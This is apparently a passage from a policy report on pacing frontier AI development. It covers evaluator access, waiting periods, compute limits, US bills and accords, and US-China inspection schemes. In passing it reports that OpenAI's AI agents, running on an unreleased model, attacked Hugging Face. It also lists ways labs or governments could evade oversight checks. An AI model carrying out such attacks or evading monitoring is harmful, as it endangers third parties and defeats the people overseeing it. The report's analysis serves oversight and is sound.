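Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press described the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

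The three reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

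Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have sensible rules about how staff share secrets, even with an approved evaluator, and an employee can break those rules while trying to do the evaluator's work properly. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rules allowed and whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches unrelated to safety, none of which is public.

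Whoever is right, another OpenAI employee who notices a problem now has to wonder which ways of telling METR could get her fired. The Evaluator Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation and entitle them to candid conversations with staff, but they don't explicitly protect the staff who take part. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. A written promise not to fire anyone for doing so in good faith would help more than encouragement.

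### What would a check on pacing need to observe?

An evaluator would need somewhat different evidence to check a slowdown than to test a model. The table lists four kinds of commitment and, for each, one way a company might appear to keep it without doing so.

| Commitment | What the evaluator would need to see | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Dated records of every new version, and logs of who used it and for what | Calling a new model an update of the old one |
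| Delay a large training run | The compute used by every large job | Splitting the run into "experiments" |
| Move staff to safety work | What those people actually work on | Relabeling work that mainly improves capabilities |
| Slow the overall rate of progress | Regular scores for unreleased models, on tests the company hasn't seen | Keeping the best model out of the tests |

Compute is the best place to start because a company's records should account for all its chip-hours. A company with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours available each day. If its records account for only 2.2 million, the evaluator should ask what happened to the other 200,000. Some chips will have been idle or broken, but a large training run would be hard to hide in a gap that someone checks every day. The evaluator would also have to know about every data center the company rents, or the company could move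 the work to an undisclosed one.

Once the list of jobs is complete, the evaluator doesn't have to read all of it. If 1% of jobs break the rule, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time, by the same formula as for testing a model. A random sample would probably miss a single enormous job that breaks the rule, so the evaluator should examine all the largest jobs and sample the rest.

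The results of checks like these could also remain more useful after redaction than a judgment about safety would. Anthropic treats information about its compute and training as commercially sensitive, so it is unlikely to let METR publish the figures. But METR could report that it had checked every large job and that the company had waited the full 14 days, without revealing how many chips the company has. Readers would have to trust METR's honesty, but not its judgment on a difficult scientific question.

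In the game between two racing companies, such an evaluator would bring p, the chance of catching a cheat, close to 1, but the penalty, F, would still be small because an evaluator has no power to fine anyone or stop a training run. It can publish a breach, which would embarrass the company and perhaps lead a rival to abandon its own restraint. "I don't think that's sufficient," Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi about safety measures that rest on the companies' goodwill. California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A company could not then end the inspections by withdrawing its invitation.

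## What rules could slow AI development?

A rule slows AI development if it makes companies wait before they train a model or use it in research. As of December 2026, no American law written for frontier AI required such a wait. California and a few other states required companies to publish information, and six companies had promised the White House that they would hire auditors. The proposals for 2027 range from a wait of two or three months after each new model to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

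HAI's summary lists oversight on the public's behalf among the Stanford panelists' remedies, which could mean almost any of the rules in this table.

| Rule | What it delays | How a company could comply at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Nothing directly | Publish the documents and carry on |
| Testing before release | Sales to customers | Use the unreleased model internally |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model in AI research | Keep working with the previous model |
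| Limit on compute | Large training runs or experiments | Get more out of each chip |
| Ban | All work on the forbidden kind of AI | Stay just outside the definition |
| Liability | Whatever the company fears a lawsuit over | Buy insurance or accept the risk |

### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety procedures, disclose their tests and report critical safety incidents. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, as Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

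A company can obey a transparency law without delaying anything. If it planned to start a training run in March, it can publish its safety procedures in February and start on time. Disclosure may still slow a company indirectly, because the public can hold it to a published promise. Amodei defends the transparency laws mainly because disclosure helps the people who write later rules. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and he thought detailed rules would probably create pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. By June 2026 he considered the dangers clear enough for binding regulation.

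The federal government has its own voluntary framework for reviewing companies' frontier models, which supports a June 2 executive order. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework. As long as it stayed secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether the reviews were delaying any model.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which some reports list as SpaceX. The title is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

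The companies accepted four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and board scrutiny, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. On December 3, they and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four central goals of their accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. Each company should have an internal safety team and outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters. Board reviews also have a January deadline, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

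Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the voluntary accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord gives frontier AI companies four weeks to find an auditor. That is very little time, but OpenAI and Anthropic already have outside assessors, so they should have little trouble meeting the deadline. Hiring an auditor doesn't delay a model, and the accord can't compel a company to hold one back after a bad audit.

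The administration intended this light regulation. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). However, Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. If it did, the January standards would matter much more because they could become the legal minimum.

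### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, Amodei outlined a law with five elements. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run.
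3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. An agency would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The risk assessments and the evaluators would mostly produce information. The power to block a training run is a far bigger change. Amodei had asked for less in a June essay, which proposed letting the government block or reverse a model's release after testing. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval before they carry passengers. Qualified outsiders would test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

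A power that applied only to model releases would not have covered most of the agents in the July attack, because they ran on an unreleased research model. It would also leave companies free to use unreleased models in AI research. The November proposal covers such models.

*AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes the testing and the capability thresholds together as close to "a license to train". An official who refuses such a license has the difficult task of judging how dangerous a model will be before it exists. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would rather the government made them than the companies did. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that the decisions aren't arbitrary or secretive. Anthropic had reason to want one, because in June the government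 gave it 90 minutes to withdraw Fable.

### How would a speed limit work?

Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering training data, which AI companies have let them do for years. At the other end, a model builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding, and the successor does the same. He calls this "full RSI" and thinks it may be possible soon. With the waiting period, he tries to draw a line somewhere between the two.

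His proposed law would start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. In Anthropic's own experiment, the wait lasts 14 days and begins when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, nobody may use the model for research to make future models more capable, although Parekh notes that safety and security staff can use it immediately.

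The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) sees the gap between the shorter and longer waits as a sign of pressure from investors and the AI race. Häggström objects that Amodei won't impose the longer wait on Anthropic without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. Those competitors are still advancing. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

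The effect of a wait depends on how quickly models follow one another. Suppose a company needs C days to get from one frontier model to the next, and all work on the next one stops during a wait of W days. Each cycle then takes C + W days, so the number of cycles in a year falls by

W / (C + W)

| Cycle without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% fewer cycles | 25% fewer | 33% fewer |
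| 30 days | 32% fewer cycles | 67% fewer | 75% fewer |

A 14-day wait would barely affect a company that produces a new model every six months. If AI sped up research so much that a new model was ready every month, the same wait would cut the number of new models by almost a third. This is a good feature for a safety rule, since the wait would slow development only slightly at today's pace but much more if development started to accelerate out of control.

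But researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. Suppose they worked at 80% of their usual speed. A 90-day wait would then delay them by only 18 days. A 180-day cycle would become 198 days, and the number of cycles would fall by 9% instead of 33%. The 14-day wait would delay them by less than three days.

The 80% is an invented figure. It is plausible if each model is somewhat better than the last, but would be too high if the new model could do research the old one couldn't do at all. In that case the wait would come closer to stopping work.

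A speed limit would also restrict the feedback loop. Researchers could keep building new models with an old one, but no new model could help build another until its own wait was over. With a 90-day wait, improvements could pass from one generation to the next only about four times a year, however fast the AI worked. A 14-day wait would be a weak limit, because it would allow this 26 times a year.

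The legal wait would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so lawmakers would have to define what regulators should compare it with. If they chose the best model in the industry, a company in second place could catch up with the leader without waiting. If they chose the company's own previous model, the company could avoid the wait by making many small upgrades. Ten upgrades of 3% each compound to about 34%, although none of them looks significant alone. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had been through a full wait.

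The exemption for safety work creates another loophole, because better methods for controlling a model can also make it more useful. Amodei wants to prevent full RSI, but a 90-day wait would only postpone it. After that, a company could let the model build its successor unaided, unless the agency extended the wait or another rule prohibited it.

### Should governments limit compute instead?

Amodei considered slowing frontier AI development by limiting the compute available for AI research or by holding back models that lack adequate safeguards. He is open to both but more enthusiastic about the second, because it gives companies a reason to build safer models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He suggests that Congress let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when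 to hold a model back. Lifland prefers to limit compute.

Inspectors can count chips, but they have no comparable way to count safety, so a compute limit would probably lead to fewer disputes. However, it would have to be severe. In the formula that Tadepalli used to explain Anthropic's acceleration, the pace of software progress depends on research compute raised to the power 0.45. Halving the compute, with the same research labor, gives

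0.5^0.45 ≈ 0.73

Progress would slow by only 27%. To halve the pace, a government would have to cut research compute by almost 80%.

But AI agents now do some of that labor, and they need chips too. If the limit covered those chips and also halved the labor, progress would slow by half. A company would be tempted to disguise research agents as ordinary customer use, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were used for as well as how many there were.

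Parekh points out that a cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips, while capability thresholds wouldn't. Nvidia therefore has a commercial reason to prefer thresholds if it has to accept one of them.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

The bill that Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would go furthest. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban developing or deploying any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It would also cover systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

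The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency set rules and a process for reviewing models. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command.

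Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Some AI company employees still support the bill, including the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

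The definition is the bill's weak point. A prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already match human performance across a broad range of tasks, while their developers could list everyday jobs that the models still do badly. Testing whether a system could disempower humanity is even harder, because a direct test would be unsafe. A model that was superhuman at AI research but mediocre at most other things might also fall outside the first definition, even though few systems would speed up development more. The pause on advanced AI would probably cover such a model, but only until the agency's rules replaced it.

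### What can liability do?

Under American negligence law, a company may have to pay for harm if it failed to take reasonable care. In Judge Learned Hand's well-known 1947 version of the test for reasonable care, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by the probability that the precaution would have prevented it.

Suppose a two-month delay costs a company $2 billion and lowers the chance of a $500 billion accident by one percentage point. The delay prevents $5 billion of harm on average, so skipping it would be negligent. But a company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so the delay reduces its own losses by only $1 billion on average, and it saves money by skipping the delay and risking a lawsuit. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap between the harm and the company's losses, because an insurer risking its own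 money would want to inspect the company's precautions.

Amodei wants to keep existing liability alongside new rules, so a company that followed the rules could still have to pay damages if it was careless. Mowshowitz strongly agrees. Without that liability, a company would have little reason to do more than the legal minimum, even when its own tests showed that the minimum was too low. Mowshowitz also thinks liability isn't enough on its own.

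### Should federal law override state law?

A federal law "pre-empts" state laws when it overrides them. In 2025, supporters of pre-emption tried to stop states from regulating AI without creating any federal rules to replace the state ones, and Amodei publicly opposed this. A draft federal bill from June 2026 offered a framework of federal rules but would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A company that produces a new frontier model every 180 days would produce about six in that time.

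Companies have a fair argument for a single national rule, because 50 states could set 50 different waiting periods. A national developer would probably follow the strictest one everywhere, which would let one state set the pace for the country. People who want to slow AI development may see that as the main advantage of state laws, though those who want it to go faster will see it as the main problem.

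Pre-emption therefore matters a great deal for pacing. If Congress passed a law that required only disclosure and overrode state rules, California could no longer adopt a waiting period. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz would accept pre-emption on subjects such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety, but at most a very narrow version for frontier models.

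The dispute doesn't follow party lines neatly. Parekh notes that Trump signed an order to curtail state AI laws, but both Republican and Democratic states kept legislating. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate still offered competing views in early December.

### What could pass in the new Congress?

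Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026 and take control in January. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill.

Trump can veto any AI bill that Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republicans to join them. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the veto threat makes light-touch regulation the realistic option.

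This makes a ban very unlikely before 2029. Sanders and Casar will also have to reintroduce their bill, because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins. A law that made the White House Accord binding has a better chance, since Trump has already signed the voluntary version. It would slow development only if Congress added a waiting period or a power to block training, and Trump has rejected a slowdown. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive the election, though a federal standard is possible. The first binding limit on the pace of development, if there is one, may well come from a state.

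### Would the rules protect the leaders or help China?

When AI company employees asked in July for ways to pace AI, critics accused them of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found merit in the criticism. Amodei's rules would spare small companies because the rules apply only at or near the frontier. But a challenger would face the full cost of testing and evaluators just as it caught up with leaders that already had the staff to handle them. A speed limit could have the opposite effect if it applied only to models that went beyond the best in the industry, because it would hold back the leader and let others catch up.

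Some opponents ask why the companies need a law to slow down. According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, David Sacks, who designed the administration's hands-off policy, told Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down, since his company was the frontier. That is a fair reply to an executive who asks for permission, but it doesn't address the reason for having a law, which is that a competitor could keep going.

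Penalties are another difficulty. A fine of $1 million, the most California can seek for one violation of SB 53, wouldn't deter a company that gained $500 million by skipping a 60-day wait. The penalties in the Sanders and Casar bill are large enough, but a jury might hesitate to send a researcher to prison over a disputed definition.

The most common objection in Washington is that American rules would let China catch up. Saunders reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson gave this warning in September when he opposed a moratorium. Amodei thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and would use export controls to help preserve it. But he estimates that the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

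If progress depends on the number of model cycles and China's pace doesn't change, a rule that cut American progress by a third would use up a six-month lead over China in 18 months and a twelve-month lead in three years. If researchers kept working during the waiting period and lost only 9% of their progress, a six-month lead would last five and a half years and a twelve-month lead eleven years, but the rule would also gain much less time for safety research. Changing the waiting period wouldn't avoid this trade-off. Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead would last, and he thinks that would probably require an international agreement.

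## Could the United States and China slow down together?

They could, if both governments wanted to and each let the other's inspectors into its AI companies. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to discuss AI and to contact each other about serious incidents, but not to slow AI development.

Stanford HAI cites competition between the United States and China as one reason a simple pause is hard to imagine. Each government is in much the same position as a company racing a rival, except that no court or regulator can bind both governments the way a law can bind two American companies. An agreement between them would probably last only as long as each could see that the other was keeping it.

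### How far apart are they?

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead in AI models at about four to eight months, a little shorter than Amodei's estimate. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance in Shanghai, also thinks Chinese models still trail the most advanced American ones. But Chinese models are often cheaper to use and, by some measures, just as capable.

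The United States is further ahead in chips. In a 2026 paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies hold "a substantial lead in compute". Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI supercomputers found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China. The survey missed many machines and is now more than a year old, so that five-to-one ratio is only approximate.

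The gap between American and Chinese models is smaller than a chip lead of that size should produce on its own, partly because Chinese developers can learn from American models.

### What did the July letter ask for?

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its one request is for the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI research done by AI. Its signatories argue that society may need more time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

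On the first day, 867 people signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name and 267 anonymously. The total had passed 1,300 by August 4, when Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey endorsed the letter (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). The signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

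Support varied more across companies than that list suggests. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an early count of 546 signatories at Anthropic, or about 10% of its employees on LinkedIn. The share was about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's company was conspicuously missing.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

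The letter does not call on anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but do want to be able to arrange one later, with a third party verifying compliance. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. He thought a slowdown could begin with just the United States and China.

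Nate Soares found the letter too soft. He objected that the phrase "address emerging risks" could cover anything from a hacked company to human extinction, and that "security measures" would be useless against a superintelligence that improves itself. Mowshowitz replied that the letter was deliberately vague so that people could sign without agreeing on how bad things might get. This probably won signatures, but it also means that the thousand names on the letter don't show how many people support any particular slowdown.

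### How did Beijing respond?

China's sharpest replies came in September and were aimed at Amodei's essay, which discusses China at length, while the letter doesn't mention it. Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous, and not only for Americans, and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. He also wanted action against chip smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

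Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* attributes that phrase to Beijing, but it comes from the editorial, not the ministry.

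The editorial acknowledges the danger, arguing that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", as quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Similarly, Xi Jinping has called for a global framework to govern AI, and the head of the Ministry of State Security wants to speed up the creation of a system for managing AI's security risks. None of these statements commits China to slowing down, but they give American negotiators a starting point.

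Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the problem as Beijing sees it. If Washington wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to the best chips, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" According to Asia Times (2026), some less diplomatic Chinese commentators said Washington had sought the September talks because it feared losing the race.

American suspicion is just as strong. An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a defense think tank, argues that Beijing favors arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. It says courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. Outsiders can't verify Beijing's secret intentions, but if the essay is right, its argument counts mainly against a treaty that relies on each country to police itself.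 A treaty that put American inspectors inside Chinese companies would depend much less on Chinese courts.

### How could inspectors discover a breach?

An agreement would first need observable limits. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), by Choussat and Khoja, suggests several. Governments could restrict how long AI agents may work on AI research without human involvement, how much compute a company uses to run models internally, and how much a model may improve after pretraining. They could also forbid agents from starting training runs and reserve some data centers solely for serving customers.

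The inspectors would then have to find the chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, and a chip factory is very hard to hide. Inspectors could compare the manufacturers' production and sales records with the chips each country declares.

Suppose the records show that 3 million chips have gone to a country, and that inspectors can account for them to within 2%. That sounds precise, but 2% of 3 million is 60,000 chips. If a frontier training run needs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, a secret site with 60,000 chips could finish the same run in

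9,000,000 / 60,000 = 150 days

A site with 6,000 chips would need 1,500 days, or about four years. Inspectors therefore need to find large groups of chips within months, but they don't have to find every chip.

Electricity use would help reveal the large sites. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts including its cooling, 60,000 chips would use 90 megawatts, about as much as 75,000 American homes. A secret site that size would need a big power connection or its own generators, and satellites could spot the construction and perhaps the waste heat. The 6,000-chip site would use only 9 megawatts and could pass for a factory.

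At the declared sites, inspectors could count the machines and check what they are doing. The AI Futures Project suggests network taps, devices that monitor the data moving between chips. Training a large model usually requires many chips to exchange a lot of data, while a chip answering customers' questions mostly exchanges data with a few neighboring chips. A tap can therefore help inspectors distinguish training from answering questions without reading customers' messages.

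Finally, under what Choussat and Khoja call "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the companies. They could read, but not change, each company's internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, walk around the buildings, and question staff. Most AI companies already log their experiments, and many record employees' screens and keystrokes, so the inspectors would mainly need access to existing systems. They could use AI to search the material.

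Each method covers gaps in the others. If sales records had a 50% chance of exposing a secret project, electricity use another 50% and a talkative employee 30%, the chance that all three would miss it is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 17.5%

This assumes that the three methods fail independently. A government running the project could falsify the sales records, disguise the power supply and watch the employees all at once. The true chance of missing the project would then be higher.

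### Would human auditors be enough?

Choussat and Khoja argue that inspectors with wide access could verify a slowdown now, without new technology. The usual objection is that neither country would accept checks that expose its companies' secrets, and that the technology for checking computing work while keeping it private isn't ready. A determined government could extract the secret keys that identify a chip, or use a laser to alter the data inside it, to fake a report of what the chip was doing.

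Choussat and Khoja propose giving up on the secrecy. They argue that the companies' secrets leak anyway, through staff who change jobs, published research, spies and hackers, so inspectors would reveal little that a foreign government couldn't already get. This is probably true of many research ideas, but the argument is less convincing for a complete, up-to-date view of everything a company does, since a spy gets fragments and may not know which ones matter.

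The US government would also have to let Chinese officials read Anthropic's internal messages, a complete change of attitude from June, when it barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from using Fable. The Chinese government would presumably find it just as hard to let American officials read Chinese companies' internal messages.

Inside a declared company, though, the claim is fairly strong. Faking the daily work of a thousand researchers would be much harder than faking one chip's report, which is a technical trick. The company would have to produce matching code, meetings, computing jobs and electricity bills, and anyone involved could expose the deception.

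The claim is weaker for secret sites. Sales records show a chip's first buyer but not its current location, and smugglers keep their chips out of these records. China also makes some of its own AI chips, so inspectors would need access to its factories too. The AI Futures Project calls machines outside the inspectors' view "dark compute" and wants governments to act now to prevent much of it from accumulating. It also thinks an international agreement needs sturdier hardware checks than a domestic one, because a government can tamper with equipment in ways that a company usually can't. Without such preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips to convince the other that it was complying.

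Secret sites would also become more useful over time. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given model every year, after two years the 6,000-chip site could finish that four-year run in about one year. Choussat and Khoja partly allow for this by treating human inspection as a way to gain years in which the two countries could develop better methods. In a policy plan in August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, similarly asked the US government to speed up work on verification technology and to gather better intelligence on foreign AI development, which would help to find undeclared sites.

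If one country refused to admit inspectors, Choussat and Khoja suggest that the other could still slow it down by cutting off its chip supplies or secretly sabotaging its training runs. That threat might deter cheating, but it would be dangerous to rely on. They list retaliatory sabotage among the disasters that an agreement should prevent.

Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades, even while the Soviet Union was collapsing. This shows that bitter rivals can accept intrusive inspection. But warheads are easier to inspect than AI research. An inspector can count them without understanding how they work, and the number doesn't change much from week to week. New START, the last of the treaties behind these inspections, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. An AI company can start thousands of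 computing jobs in a day, so inspectors would have to be there all the time.

Nuclear history also supports the worry about secret sites. Before 1991, Iraq worked on a nuclear weapon while international inspectors visited the sites it had declared. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

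In one respect, cooperation might be easier on AI than on nuclear weapons. A country that cheats on a nuclear treaty gets a weapon it controls, whereas a country that secretly builds a misaligned superintelligence could be among the victims, as the speaker says in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty. That risk deters cheating only if the government believes in it, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

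### Would slowing down at home let China catch up?

If American companies slowed down, China would catch up, but perhaps more slowly than the size of the American lead suggests. The AI Futures Project argues that much of China's progress comes from American work, through published research, stolen algorithms or entire models, and distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers. An American slowdown would leave less new material to copy.

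The project estimates that if the United States stopped completely, China would need about a year to catch up. China is four to eight months behind at its present pace, so the estimate implies that it would advance at between a third and two thirds of that pace without new American work to draw on.

The effect on a partial slowdown is easy to calculate. Take a lead of six months and assume that half of China's progress depends on America's. If American companies slow to two thirds of their present pace, China's pace becomes

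0.5 + 0.5 × (2/3) ≈ 0.83

China then gains about 0.17 months on the United States every month, so a six-month lead lasts three years. It would last 18 months if China's pace didn't depend on America's.

The assumption of one half matters a great deal and is hard to check. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. This dispute is about whether the copying is legitimate and doesn't establish how much Chinese models gain from it. The Chinese companies are best placed to know that.

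China could also come to depend less on American AI. Cai expects more American pressure to push China from trying to catch up with closed American models to competing around open models that anyone can use and improve. If so, an American slowdown would hold China back less each year.

The risk of theft is another argument for slowing down. American companies can't yet protect their models against a foreign government, according to the AI Futures Project, so racing ahead may make a more powerful model available for China to steal. A company that slowed down and spent the time on security could have a longer lead where it matters most. This depends on companies improving their security, which a slower pace wouldn't guarantee.

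The people who want to slow down accept that the United States has a limited lead. The AI Futures Project thinks the country could gain at most a year or so by acting alone, and would then have to speed up again if China were about to overtake it. Restarting would take time, so Washington would need to decide well before the lead had gone, and its intelligence on Chinese models might be wrong. An agreement with China could allow a slowdown of years or even decades.

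The project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* also describes what such an agreement might look like. Even with the slowdown, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who introduce an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors.

### How do export controls fit in?

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to these the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap with the United States.

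Export controls can appeal to someone who wants a slowdown because a longer American lead allows more time for one. With half of China's progress dependent on America's, a complete American halt would use up a six-month lead in 12 months and a nine-month lead in 18. If export controls added three months to the lead, they would therefore add six months to the time available for safety work. Amodei can thus call for a slower pace and tighter controls in the same essay without contradicting himself.

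The controls may also make a joint slowdown harder. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* warns that they could speed up China's development of its own high-end chips and lead suppliers to rearrange their business so that future controls don't affect them. Chinese commentators say much the same. ChinAI's argument depends partly on when AI becomes decisive. If that happens within a few years, China may not have time to build a chip industry that can replace what it is losing. If it is more than a decade away, the controls do more harm and bring less benefit.

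Export controls therefore suit a short American slowdown better than a long joint one. A 15-year agreement would give China plenty of time to build its own chip industry. Inspectors could then learn much less from the sales records of American and allied companies, and would depend more on Chinese factories sharing their records.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of governing AI through the hardware it needs. Counting chips to verify an agreement relies on the same idea. Unlike the controls, though, counting would require China's cooperation, and China has little reason to cooperate while Washington uses chips to hold it back. Washington could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections. That would be a real concession, but it would also shorten the American lead, so the inspections would have to be reliable.

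The US government has begun to restrict models as well as chips. Wang and Zhang wrote in China Daily that the June order against Fable and Mythos echoed Cold War tactics (*Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, 2026).

### What have the two governments agreed?

Officials began planning talks on AI in the summer, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading for the United States. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected the officials to try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

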